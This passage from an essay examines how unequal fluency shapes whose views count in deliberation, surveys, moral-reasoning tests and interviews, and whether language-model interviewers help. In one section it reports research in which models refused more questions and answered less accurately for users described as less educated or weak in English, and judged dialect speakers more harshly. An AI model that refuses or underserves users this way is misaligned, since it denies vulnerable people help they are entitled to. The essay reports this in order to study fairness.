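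With five members, an equal share of the talking is 20 per cent. The table gives the average share per person.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman, each man | Unanimity: each woman, each man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0%, 21.8% | 17.9%, 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6%, 22.2% | 17.6%, 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3%, 25.5% | 17.3%, 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4%, 18.3% | 17.8%, 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman in a group of men spoke for about 60 per cent as long as each man. Under unanimity she spoke for nearly as long as they did, perhaps because the group could not reach a decision without her agreement. Unanimity also helped a lone man, who did almost 29 per cent of the talking in a group with four women. Women's opinions about redistribution did not explain the gaps in speaking time, nor did the possibility that someone else had already made their point.

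Afterwards each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were in the minority, a woman received the most votes in 13 per cent of majority-rule groups and 25 per cent of unanimous ones. Where women were in the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 per cent. No lone woman received the most votes under majority rule, but there were only nine such groups, and this result would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. People who talked more received more votes. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that the gender gap in talking accounts for 59 per cent of the combined effect of the decision rule and the number of women on the gender gap in influence. They randomised the rule and the number of women but not how much each person spoke, so the estimate assumes that nothing else causes both gaps.

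Here an expression gap turns into an uptake gap, although being named as influential is a measure of reputation, and the experiment did not test whether the quieter members changed their minds. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a later analysis of the same experiment by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, offers a mechanism. In groups with few women and majority rule, women received more negative than positive interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. When groups had more women or had to decide unanimously, women received more positive than negative interruptions.

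Listeners can also give some people's arguments less weight even when those people speak no differently from others. In *Discursive Inequity and the Internal Exclusion of Women Speakers*, Beauvais (2021) gave word-for-word the same arguments to characters who appeared to be male or female, and the arguments carried less authority when they came from the female characters. Since the wording didn't differ, this is the prejudice that Sanders described.

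The clearest case of people following an advantaged speaker comes from meetings with little structure. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which well-educated discussion leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. But a leader, unlike a fluent member of the group, can choose which point to take up next and when to end the discussion, so an uneducated leader might also have had a strong influence.

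### Moderators, briefings, private votes and separate groups

Siu credits the even results in her polls to their design, including the briefing materials, the experts and perhaps most of all the moderators, who invited everyone to speak and kept the tone courteous. Luskin and colleagues add that participants do not have to reach a joint decision, that moderators discourage shows of hands, and that random assignment keeps the groups mixed. These explanations are plausible, but the polls used the features together, so it is impossible to tell from the results which ones mattered. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge this and name the experiment on decision rules as the notable exception.

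A moderator mainly affects who speaks. In Siu's polls, which had human moderators, men and women talked for about the same amount of time. In the 2021 poll, which was moderated by software, men talked for a third to a half longer. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the participants' ages, the topics and the decades all differed. Inviting Peter to speak gives him a turn but doesn't by itself help him explain his view. If he says "it's just not right", a good moderator will ask what isn't, while a hurried one will thank him and call on Joan. Karpowitz and colleagues observe that moderators often care more about airing a range of views than about equal time. A moderator with strong opinions also creates the same problem as the leader in São Tomé.

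People depend less on one another for facts and arguments when they have briefing materials. If the council prints in its leaflet that hospital visiting ends at eight and the last daytime bus leaves at six, the group can weigh that even if Peter never manages to say it and Joan stays at home. But the leaflet can only include what its writers thought of. They could have found the visiting hours in a timetable, but they would have had to ask somebody about the woman who sits in her kitchen every night.

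For day two of the 2021 poll, the model implies an average of about 3.7 contributions with an argument from a baseline participant and 10.2 from a white man with a degree, including people who offered no arguments. Suppose a town had two equally sized groups that spoke at these rates, and 60 per cent of the talkative group and 30 per cent of the quieter one held some value. If an organiser estimated public support by counting arguments in the transcript, the talkative group would have 74 per cent of the weight, and the estimate would be about 7 points too high. Counting private votes instead would avoid this error.

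The private vote corrects only the total, not the inequality in the discussion. Members of Karpowitz and colleagues' groups also voted in secret, and they still gave the credit to those who had talked most. A council that wants only the percentage in favour of the bus can tolerate a good deal of unequal talking, provided that people have other sources of information and answer for themselves. If it also wants to publish residents' reasons, it will take them from the transcript, where one person may have supplied three times as many arguments as another. Any group that has to write a joint statement faces the same problem, because its members will draft it from what they remember hearing.

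Separate groups change who is listening. In the experiment on decision rules, women talked for longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men did not benefit from all-male groups. This evidence is about white American women discussing redistribution and may not apply to working-class residents or people with little schooling. A separate group will also include someone in Joan's position.

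Separation also has a drawback if Luskin and colleagues are right that mixed groups bring out more varied information. Better-off residents who never hear about the kitchen cannot take it into account. An organiser could avoid this by holding a separate session first and a mixed one afterwards, the order that Pottle favours. To test this, researchers could offer the first session to a random half of the less fluent participants. They would then need to check whether those people raised more of their concerns in the mixed groups, and whether the others took the concerns up.

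## Who answers surveys and interviews, and in what terms

When people fill in a questionnaire at home instead of speaking in a group, nobody interrupts them or puts things better than they do. But they can leave a question blank or tick "don't know", and some kinds of people do this more than others.

### Who says "don't know"

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, Bourdieu (1973) challenged the pollsters' assumption that everyone can produce an opinion on anything. He found that women left questions in French polls unanswered more often than men, and that this gap widened as questions became more political. The gap in non-response between more and less educated people widened as questions demanded more knowledge. On ethical questions, such as whether to punish children, non-response differed only slightly between social classes.

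Bourdieu puts no figures on these gaps, but less educated people have more trouble with political questions than with ethical ones, which suggests that the difficulty isn't with answering questions in general. He argues that to answer a political question, a person has to see it as political and have political categories to apply to it. Both depend on education, so he compares the chance of having an opinion on such a question with the chance of visiting a museum. People can also answer from what he calls a "class ethos", a set of implicit values absorbed since childhood. Peter might tick "don't know" if a survey asks whether the council should rationalise subsidised transport, but answer at once if it asks whether it is right to leave old people alone every evening. Neither question requires him to compose an answer, but the first fails to capture his value because it is worded in someone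 else's terms.

Pollsters tend to choose terms that suit the people who pay them. In the files of French polling institutes, Bourdieu and his colleagues found more than 200 questions about education from the years after the unrest of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether teachers should teach differently.

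Laurison, in *Willingness to State an Opinion*, finds that Americans with lower incomes say "don't know" to political questions more often than others do, even after allowing for education, cognitive ability and engagement with the survey. A lack of skill is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some people, regardless of ability, may feel that politics is not their business.

Newspapers often leave people who don't reply out of the poll percentages they report. In one of Bourdieu's examples, 20 per cent of people approve of the government, 50 per cent disapprove and 30 per cent don't reply. Leaving out the 30 per cent raises disapproval to 71 per cent. But if everyone who didn't reply approves of the government, the public is evenly split.

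In his book *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky calls this kind of error "exclusion bias". He found that some opponents of school integration concealed their view by answering "don't know". That finding depends on a statistical estimate of what people who gave no opinion think, so he tried the same method on an election, where the result is known. He reports that it predicted the 1989 vote for mayor of New York more accurately than the raw tracking polls did. The missing opinions on integration were conservative, but *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* found that the error can go in the opposite direction on economic policy, so pollsters can't apply one correction to every topic.

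### Whether open questions measure fluency

Open questions require people to compose an answer, and people skip them more often than closed ones, both online and by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Even when an open question needs only a few words, many people give no substantive answer. A 2023 blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) reports that over sixty years about 11 per cent of Americans' answers to the question about the country's most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", about as many as named health care, civil rights and social welfare combined.

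Critics suspect that open questions partly measure how well people can put an answer into words. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this with questions from the Center for Political Studies, an American survey organisation, and found that almost everyone answered. The few who didn't seemed to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer open questions in general. In a 1991 experiment, Geer found that open answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

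These findings are reassuring about people who don't answer, but less so about someone like Peter, who would write "it's just not right" and count as having answered.

Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) covers 30 open-ended questions that Pew asked its online panel of more than 10,000 American adults between 2018 and 2021. The share who left the box empty ranged from 4 to 25 per cent, with a median of 13 per cent. Pew counted any entry, even "??", as an answer. People with less education, women, younger adults, and Black and Hispanic adults skipped questions more often.

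Median non-response was 12 per cent for questions that called for one word or a short sentence and 17 per cent for those that called for several sentences. People with no more than a high school diploma skipped all three kinds much more often than people with postgraduate degrees. This gap didn't shrink much when one word was enough, which suggests that composing an answer isn't the main obstacle and supports Geer's view that interest matters more than ability. Median non-response was also higher among people who leaned towards neither party (31 per cent) than among Republicans and Democrats (13 per cent each), which supports the same view.

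People with more education also write more when they do answer. For questions that called for at least a short sentence, answers averaged 107 characters from people with a postgraduate degree, 102 from those with a bachelor's degree, 89 from those with some college and 74 from those with a high school diploma or less. People using computers averaged 113 characters and people using phones 80, a gap of 33 characters, the same as between the most and least educated groups. If less educated people are more likely to answer on a phone, part of the education gap is due to the device.

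At these rates, skipped questions alone have a small effect on a total. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 60 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second hold a particular value. If the first group skips the question 4 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, the two ends of Pew's range, the recorded share is 46.8 per cent instead of the true 45. If someone summarising the answers also weights them by length, 107 characters for the first group and 74 for the second, the recorded share rises to 49.5 per cent. The real effect of skipped questions may be larger than in Pew's data, because people who dislike answering questions are unlikely to join a survey panel.

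### A test that supplies the reasons

Psychologists who study moral development had a similar problem, and some changed their method because of it. Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasons they gave on a scale of six stages. At the first three stages people appeal to their own interests and relationships, at the fourth to law and order, and at the top two to principles that others could share.

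Kohlberg gave people credit only for reasoning they could explain and defend. Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience*, observe that this takes skill in articulation and persuasion, which few people have without a great deal of education. Interviewers rarely found anyone at Kohlberg's top two stages in any country. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, attribute this partly to what they call a "verbal constraint" in his method.

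James Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test, replaced this production task with a recognition task. Participants read six dilemmas. For each one, they rate the importance of a list of considerations and rank the four that matter most. For the Heinz dilemma, one item is whether a community's laws will be upheld, and another is whether it is natural for a loving husband to care so much that he would steal. Narvaez and Gleason say the items are statements by people who took part while Rest was developing the test. The items are fragments of arguments that readers must complete. The main score measures how much weight a person gives to the items that appeal to shared principles.

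In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) compare producing moral reasons in an interview to recalling an old telephone number, and recognizing them in a test to picking that number out of a list. People find it hard to recall their number from ten years ago, but easier to pick it out of a list of five. As expected, principled thinking shows up more often in the test than in Kohlberg's interviews.

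The gap between more and less educated people remained, however. In large samples of people whose education ranged from junior high school to doctorates, education accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, while sex accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Schooling may change how people think about moral questions. A review of a dozen studies found that students' scores rose by about 0.8 of a standard deviation between their first and last years at college. But the test may still reward skill with words, since it requires the reading level of a twelve-year-old and some items are abstract.

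*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. They scored higher on the test than average teenagers of their age and than college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage seemed to come from their verbal ability rather than from any other psychological trait measured. The researchers found no support for the idea that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability.

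Rest and colleagues reply with a review of more than 20 studies, in which test scores predicted outcomes such as behaviour and political choices better than verbal ability and general intelligence could alone. Both sides may be partly right, because the Defining Issues Test may measure something besides verbal ability and still put poor readers at a disadvantage, as a mathematics test with wordy problems can. The review doesn't establish that two people with the same moral outlook but different verbal ability get the same score. The adolescents in the 1995 studies are also a poor guide to adults who struggle to read a paragraph.

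The scoring would also disadvantage Peter for a reason unrelated to fluency. It places concern for people one is fond of in the lowest of three categories, "personal interest", together with looking after oneself. If Peter cares most about the woman next door, he will score low however well he reads. Psychologists can defend this in a test of moral development, but a council that borrowed the scoring would be marking him down for what he values.

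### What an interview brings out

Interviewers can ask respondents what they mean, which isn't possible with a printed questionnaire. How much respondents then say depends partly on what they think the interviewer needs to hear.

The British sociologist Basil Bernstein argued that social classes differ in how much they leave unsaid. New Learning Online's *Basil Bernstein on Restricted and Elaborated Codes* reprints his 1971 definitions. Speakers using a restricted code share so much that they can leave much of their meaning implicit, while speakers using an elaborated code spell it out. Bernstein found restricted codes in many places, including cocktail-party routines, but he expected a high proportion of lower-working-class families to be limited to a restricted code.

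In *A Sociolinguistic Approach to Socialization*, Bernstein gives two versions of a story that a researcher named Hawkins constructed from the speech of five-year-olds in London. The children had described four pictures of boys breaking a window with a football. In the middle-class version, three boys are playing and one of them kicks the ball through the window. In the working-class version, "he kicks it and it goes through there". The second version makes sense only to someone who can see the pictures, but if the adult can see them, the child has no obvious reason to describe them.

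In a later study, 30 middle-class and 30 lower-working-class children sorted pictures of food into groups and explained why. Bernstein (1981), in *Codes, Modalities, and the Process of Cultural Reproduction*, reports that middle-class children mostly gave general reasons, such as "These come from the sea", while working-class children mostly gave reasons from their own lives, such as "It's what we have for breakfast". When the researchers asked the children to sort the pictures again in a different way, many middle-class children gave everyday reasons as well. Most working-class children kept to the same kind of reason, though almost a third had changed by the end.

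The middle-class children evidently had both kinds of reason and gave the general kind first, perhaps because they thought the adult wanted it. An interviewer who asked only once would not have learned that these children also think about food in terms of breakfast, or that some of the working-class children could give general reasons.

Bernstein sometimes linked the restricted code to a less complex way of organising experience, and suggested that it might explain why many working-class children did badly at school. But he also wrote that it contained "a vast potential of meanings" and that schools should not devalue it.

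In *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, the American linguist William Labov rejects the idea that poor children lack language and describes two interviews with Leon, an eight-year-old black boy in Harlem. In the first, Clarence Robins, a skilled black interviewer who had grown up in Harlem, asked him about fights. Leon answered "Nope" to almost everything and denied ever having hit anyone. For the next interview, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor, and used rude words to show the boys that they could say anything into the microphone. The boys then had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other.

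Because Robins conducted both interviews, his race and skill can't explain the difference between them. But he changed several things at once, including the subject, and a boy may have good reasons not to discuss his fights with an adult. The two interviews show that Leon's silence didn't reflect his ability, but one boy's case can't show how often silence hides ability. They also complicate any attempt to match people by articulacy, because a researcher who had rated Leon after the first interview would have grouped him with children who really do find it hard to talk.

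Labov also quotes Larry, a fifteen-year-old who argued, with much swearing, that nobody can know there is a God because people picture gods of every colour, and that there is therefore no heaven. Labov restates the argument in numbered steps in standard English. An interview coder unfamiliar with Larry's dialect might have recorded only that he was angry about religion. Labov adds that working-class speakers often argue more effectively than middle-class speakers, who lose their point in qualifications, but he offers no systematic evidence for this.

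Even when people do talk, the interviewer's own ideas may influence what they appear to think. Rest and colleagues point out that the interviewees in Kohlberg's reports sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory he used to define his highest stage. The interviewees in the work of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists, and those in a third team's work said they did not reason about their moral actions at all.

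### When the expected kind of reason is unfamiliar

People may talk freely and still not give the kind of reason a procedure is designed to record. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias presented stories about offensive but victimless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag, to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities considered such acts matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong, and their feelings about an act predicted their judgement better than their beliefs about whether it did harm. Haidt later wrote that he was surprised to find larger differences between classes within each country than between the two countries.

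A form that asks "Who would this harm, and how?" would suit the students. In another of the stories, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. Someone who thinks this is wrong would have to invent a victim or leave the box empty, and an interviewer who kept asking about harm might mistake their difficulty in answering for moral dumbfounding. Articulacy bias would occur if two people both condemned the meal as disrespectful, but only the one who could restate the disrespect as a harm had their objection counted. The groups in this study disagreed about the acts themselves, so the difference between their answers is not articulacy bias.

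Questions about personal choice can cause a similar problem. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation asks people what they pay attention to when they choose. A widow might live in a village where her late husband's brothers decide what happens to the land and the priest decides how to conduct a burial. She may have firm views on whether they decide well, but she makes few such choices herself, so if asked about her choices, she might describe how she buys vegetables. She would probably say more if the interviewer asked which of her neighbours had behaved well that year and how she could tell.

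Justifying a moral rule to a stranger can also seem odd. People often have to explain why they broke a rule, but rarely why the rule exists. If a visitor asks the widow why children should respect their grandparents, she may wonder whether the visitor disagrees. "Because they're your grandparents" is a natural reply, and she may see nothing to add. In Rest's scheme, people who treat established practice as reason enough belong in the middle category, below those who appeal to ideals. Kohlberg believed that people in all cultures move through his stages in the same order, but Rest and colleagues regard similarity between cultures as something for researchers to test.

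Researchers could test whether the unfamiliar situation is the obstacle by asking people to explain the same rule to an interviewer and to a child from their own family, in random order. If people gave the child fuller reasons, the interview must have kept them from giving some of their reasons.

### Methods that need fewer words

Many people can judge a statement they could not have written, and Polis, like Rest's test, relies on this. But the bias can return if fluent people are more likely to write the statements. Suppose 100 fluent residents hold one value and 100 less fluent residents hold another. Each fluent resident has a 1 per cent chance of posting a statement of their value, and each less fluent resident has a 0.2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one person posts the first value is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 18 per cent for the second (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

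Organisers can lower the risk of missing a value by collecting statements from many kinds of people before the vote, much as Rest did. They should also check that the list doesn't leave out an important answer or repeat the same answer in different words, which would give people more chances to choose it. Bourdieu found both faults in ready-made answers.

Voters may also read a statement differently from how its author meant it. Narvaez and Gleason describe earlier research in which people retold moral stories and altered the arguments to fit their own level of moral reasoning. In their study of 87 students, those with higher scores on Rest's test remembered more of the most advanced arguments, even after allowing for age and education. Plain wording would help, but some people may still take a statement to mean something simpler and vote for that.

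People can also show what they value by judging particular cases, without making abstract statements. Rest and colleagues recount the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience with an American commission on research with human subjects, whose 11 members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles behind their judgements. To learn what Peter minds about, the council could ask him to judge eight possible cuts to the bus service, covering every combination of three features: whether the neighbours can still get out in the evening, whether season tickets cost more, and whether the council consulted residents first. If Peter rejects the four cuts that strand his neighbours and accepts the other four, his concern is fairly clear even if he doesn't explain it.

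The council would still miss any concern that its cases left out. Peter may also care about the driver, who waits for people with walking sticks, but none of the eight cases would reveal this. Each added feature doubles the number of cases, so the task soon becomes too long, and the longer descriptions favour good readers.

In pairwise choice, people see two options and pick one. Each choice is simple, but n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten values make 45 pairs, and the 85 values in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial would make 3,570. An organiser who shows each person only a few pairs must estimate the rest from other people's choices, which works badly for anyone with unusual values. People also can't reject both options or say that the two belong together, and they may pick an option because it is better worded. Organisers could measure the effect of wording by writing a plain and an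 elegant version of each value and showing each version to a random half of the participants.

Pictures help people who find reading hard, but people still have to interpret them. Bernstein's colleagues chose foods that all the children would know, many of them from school lunches, and children from the two social classes still tended to group them on different principles. A researcher needed the children's explanations to know whether a child had put sardines with fish fingers because both come from the sea or because the family eats both for tea. A picture of an empty bus could suggest waste to one resident and loneliness to another. Pictures may work better for starting a conversation, as when a photograph of the bus stop at night might prompt Peter to mention the woman next door.

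Spoken answers spare people the typing, and Pew's figures for phones suggest that this may make a difference. But a recording reveals the speaker's accent, and a prejudiced listener can mark the answer down for it. A transcript removes the accent, but also the tone of voice that might have shown a listener how much Peter cared. Speaking also did not help Leon in his first interview. An organiser who wants fuller answers could let people talk at home with a friend, and have someone who knows their dialect code the recordings. However, the friend may do most of the talking, or Peter may politely agree with things the friend says.

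A council could combine several of these methods by interviewing a few dozen residents in pairs, taking statements from the recordings in the speakers' own words, and letting the whole town vote on them. If Peter mentioned the woman who sits in her kitchen every night, other residents could vote for his concern, provided that whoever chose the statements saw that it was about more than her evenings.

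## Whether a language model helps the less articulate to be heard

A council can interview a few dozen residents in pairs, but it could hardly afford to interview all 2,000. A language model could interview them all, at any hour and for as long as each resident wanted. It could work with a fragment such as "her next door, sat in that kitchen", and if Peter gave no answer to one question, it could try another. A neighbour who grew up in Gdańsk could answer in Polish. In assisted articulation the model drafts the statement, so the resident has several small production tasks and a final recognition task instead of one large production task.

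*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* explains why a model might be good at the drafting. A register is the variety of language that suits a particular purpose. In everyday English people talk about "how quickly cracks grow in glass", while engineers write "glass crack growth rate", and colleagues may not take the idea seriously until somebody puts it that way. Officials have a register too, and because models train on text in many registers, a model could turn Peter's story about the kitchen into the structured argument that a council expects.

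Models can also help people understand what they are responding to. The same chapter describes iDEM, a European project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, whose software rewrites difficult sentences. For example, it turns a statistic about life expectancy at birth into a sentence about how long babies born in Scotland were expected to live. The project found that at least 92 per cent of the sentences in its sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. But plainer text may not bring in more people. *Lost in Deliberation*, by Astier, Khallaf and colleagues, describes research in which readers preferred simplified proposals but were no more inclined to take part online.

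### Four kinds of follow-up question

The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation usually starts by asking about similar choices. That helps people who can report what they noticed but have no general principle to offer.

Some people answer with a rule or a slogan, and a ready-made phrase can stop them looking for their own words. The chatbot can then ask what the rule is meant to protect. Suppose Peter repeats what people say at meetings, that fares are high enough already. If the chatbot asks what good low fares do, he might say that they let people visit each other, which is much closer to what he cares about. But he might instead say that they save money, and the chatbot would then follow up on the wrong reason.

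Other people, like Marian, the nurse who sits with frightened patients, hold a value but cannot answer any general question about it. The chatbot can ask them about their personal history instead. To describe one night on the ward, Marian only has to say what happened, in order. Klingefjord and colleagues print in full an interview with a woman who began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot first asked her for a story, she replied with a commandment. When it asked again, she wrote that as a student she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion. A form with one box would have recorded only the accusation and the commandment.

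If the participant can't think of a story, the chatbot can ask about a role model: whom they admire for living by the value, and what that person would look out for. This suits people who make few important choices themselves, such as a widow whose brothers-in-law decide what happens to the land, and people who think it boastful to describe their own good deeds. But the chatbot asks this only after the earlier questions have failed, and by then the participant may have given up. Researchers could randomize the order of the four kinds of question to see which kind elicits the most from which participants.

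Participants still have to read and type to answer these questions, and the chatbot's language can be difficult. In the printed interview it asked the woman about "moments of reflection and change" and then "what specific elements do you attend to?" Anyone who struggled with a box headed "Grounds for objection" could struggle with that too. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident, which she could answer with a yes. Questions like that are easier to answer because they already contain most of the answer, which is one way a model's wording can replace the participant's.

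### What the 97 per cent can show

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants reached a values card, but they do not give the number of people. If the percentage is of the 500 people they recruited, about 485 reached a card and 15 did not. They do not say whether the 500 include people who opened the study and abandoned it. If those people were not counted, the figure leaves out the participants most likely to have struggled to find words.

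The designers balanced the sample by age, sex and political affiliation, but not by education. Neither their paper nor the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial breaks the 97 per cent down by education. The Institute's report gives some results by party, mentions agreement across ages and sexes, and lists income among the things to test later.

The participants were also used to answering questions in writing. They came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In a case study for prospective clients, Prolific (2024) wrote that the trial's designers needed people who were "engaged, honest, and articulate". The company checks the attention and comprehension of everyone in its pool and advertises that they give full written answers. Klingefjord told the company that the task was "heavy, cognitively demanding" and that the team had wondered whether people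 would be sophisticated enough for it, until a test with 50 participants went well. A company's marketing is weak evidence of how articulate its participants are, but the checks alone would keep out some of the people whom articulacy bias affects most.

Even if the 97 per cent covers everyone who started, less articulate participants could have ended without a card far more often than the rest. Suppose that 50 of the 500 struggle to put their views into words. If all 15 failures were in that group, its failure rate would be 30 per cent. If the failures were spread evenly, only one or two of the 50 would have ended without a card.

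The figure shows that nearly everyone in a pool like this can complete the interview. It can't show that the interview helped them, because nobody in the trial had to state a value without it. It also can't show that the cards match what the participants meant, since a model can write a fluent card from very little material.

The designers have every participant's first message, written before the chatbot asked any follow-up questions, which would help to answer the question about education. Judges who did not know the writers could rate how clearly each first message and each card states a value. If graduates' first messages were clearer than other people's but the two groups' cards were equally clear, the interview would have closed a gap in clarity, though the cards would still have to be accurate.

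### Complaints about banks

Far more people have used language models to complain about their banks. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, between 2015 and 2024. They estimate that using a model raised the chance of getting relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points.

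The earlier *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023) found a correlation between probable use of a model and success. That could have arisen because well-organised people are more likely both to use models and to win their cases. The 2026 study addresses this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether people use a model but does not otherwise affect the outcome. It also found evidence of negative selection, meaning that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use a model. If so, simply comparing users with non-users would understate the benefit, and the benefit would be going to people who need it.

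It is harder to tell whether the people using language models are the less educated. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints came from a model. By the third quarter of 2024, the share was 19.9 per cent in areas with relatively few graduates for their state and 17.4 per cent in the others. This is encouraging, because new technology usually spreads first among educated people. But the share was 18.2 per cent in highly urban areas and only 10.9 per cent elsewhere. Estimates also differed widely between Arkansas (29.2 per cent) and West Virginia (2.6 per cent), which are both among the states with the fewest graduates, though figures for small states are noisy. The data also describe areas rather than individuals, so the people using models in a less educated area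 may be its graduates.

The two studies can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose that using a model adds 6.9 points to anyone's chance of relief, and that the share of model-written text equals the share of people who used a model. The extra 2.5 points of use in less educated areas would then raise their success rate, relative to other areas, by 0.025 × 6.9, or only about 0.17 points. The 7.3-point shortfall in use outside the cities would lower the success rate there by about 0.5 points. A model would narrow the gap substantially only if weaker writers gained more from each use, which an average effect does not measure.

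It is also unclear how the model helped. Style alone made almost no difference to the AI systems in Priest's experiment, so an effect of 6.9 points seems too large to be explained by better style. Perhaps style influences the bank staff who handle complaints more than it influenced those systems. Or perhaps the models led people to include dates, sums and requests that they would have left out, which would help someone like Peter more than better style would.

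An organiser can have a model rewrite everyone's text, so that help also reaches people who would not look for it. Priest tested this with 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles. One model put them all into plain, polite English before the systems chose remedies. In the decisions of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the advantage of college-educated styles fell by 94 per cent and that of high-status styles by 87 per cent, and the model responded to the facts as strongly as before. A system called Jev went from slightly favouring older and college-educated styles to slightly favouring younger and less educated ones. All these gaps were tiny to begin with, and the rewriting did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent. A council that rewrote residents' comments would have to check which styles its own system favoured afterwards.

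### Writing tasks and job interviews

The idea that weaker writers gain most from language models comes from an influential early experiment. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second task. The ChatGPT group finished about 40 per cent faster, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained most, so the gap between good and poor writers shrank. But every participant had a college degree, and the tasks were things like press releases, which can be good without expressing anything the writer cares about.

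In a more recent trial, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI system that spoke aloud, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and their interview transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring. Of those who had a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

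That last result is the most hopeful for Peter. If people who expect to do badly would rather talk to a machine, an AI interviewer might reach residents who would never speak at a meeting. But a recruiter knows in advance what an interview has to cover, while an interviewer asking what someone values does not, and can't tell as easily when an answer is complete. The applicants also stood to gain a job by talking, whereas Peter has only a chance of keeping a bus service.

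### When the model serves some people worse

Peter won't benefit much if the model treats him worse than Joan, and some evidence suggests that models have done this. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models questions with known answers and added short descriptions of the person asking. The models answered less accurately when the description suggested little education or weak English. One model, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer nearly 11 per cent of questions when the user was described as less educated with weak English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no description.

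An interviewer doesn't need to know the answers to factual questions, but a model that gives some users less help may also ask them fewer follow-up questions or accept a vaguer card. Peter couldn't notice this, because he would never see Joan's interview.

A language model may also be prejudiced against a speaker's dialect. Priest cites matched-guise research in which models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but showed no such prejudice when the researchers mentioned race openly. The usual training to make models behave well had not removed the prejudice. A model with this prejudice might draft a card that describes the anger of Larry, the teenager Labov quoted, but leaves out his argument.

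Both findings concern models that developers have since replaced. Priest's own results, from late 2026, suggest that bias against less educated writing is now very small, at least in decisions about complaints. He tested two OpenAI models. The newer one, GPT-5-mini, responded 387 times as strongly to a change in the relevant facts as to any difference in style. The older one, GPT-4o-mini, responded 49 times as strongly, but the two models worked from different rewrites, so the comparison isn't exact.

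The remaining bias may be hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to guess who had written the complaints, it labelled 92 per cent of them as the work of college-educated people, yet its decisions favoured the styles that were meant to sound college-educated. An organiser therefore could not learn how such a model treats a writer by asking it to describe the writer's background.

Priest's experiment doesn't show whether dialect matters, because its 36 styles included neither African American English nor the English of people who learned it as adults. It also used small models on a task much simpler than an interview. An organiser could test a chatbot by having actors tell it the same story in several kinds of English. The organiser could then compare how many follow-up questions the chatbot asked, how hard those questions were to read, and whether people who knew the story could recognise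 it in the cards.

Astier and colleagues argue that the people with most to gain from assistance, such as people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, are also the most exposed when it goes wrong, particularly to biased or manipulative text. They favour what some theorists call collaborative speech, in which others help a person work out and express a claim. A good helper leaves the person more independent, but a poor one may misinterpret what the person says or decide what is good for them. This is as true of a relative or care worker as of a model, though a relative may have years of experience in telling what the person means.

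### People who would rather not talk to a machine

Some people will refuse the help. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans, chosen to match the adult population by age, sex, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising what people had said or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to an AI and the other three to a human. Respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part.

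Ratings were 0.30 points lower on average when an AI did the work, a modest effect of about 0.15 of the typical spread between ratings. Respondents also expected a lower-quality discussion. They particularly disliked the idea of an AI summarising or organising arguments, the tasks many researchers think it does best, and minded fact-checking much less.

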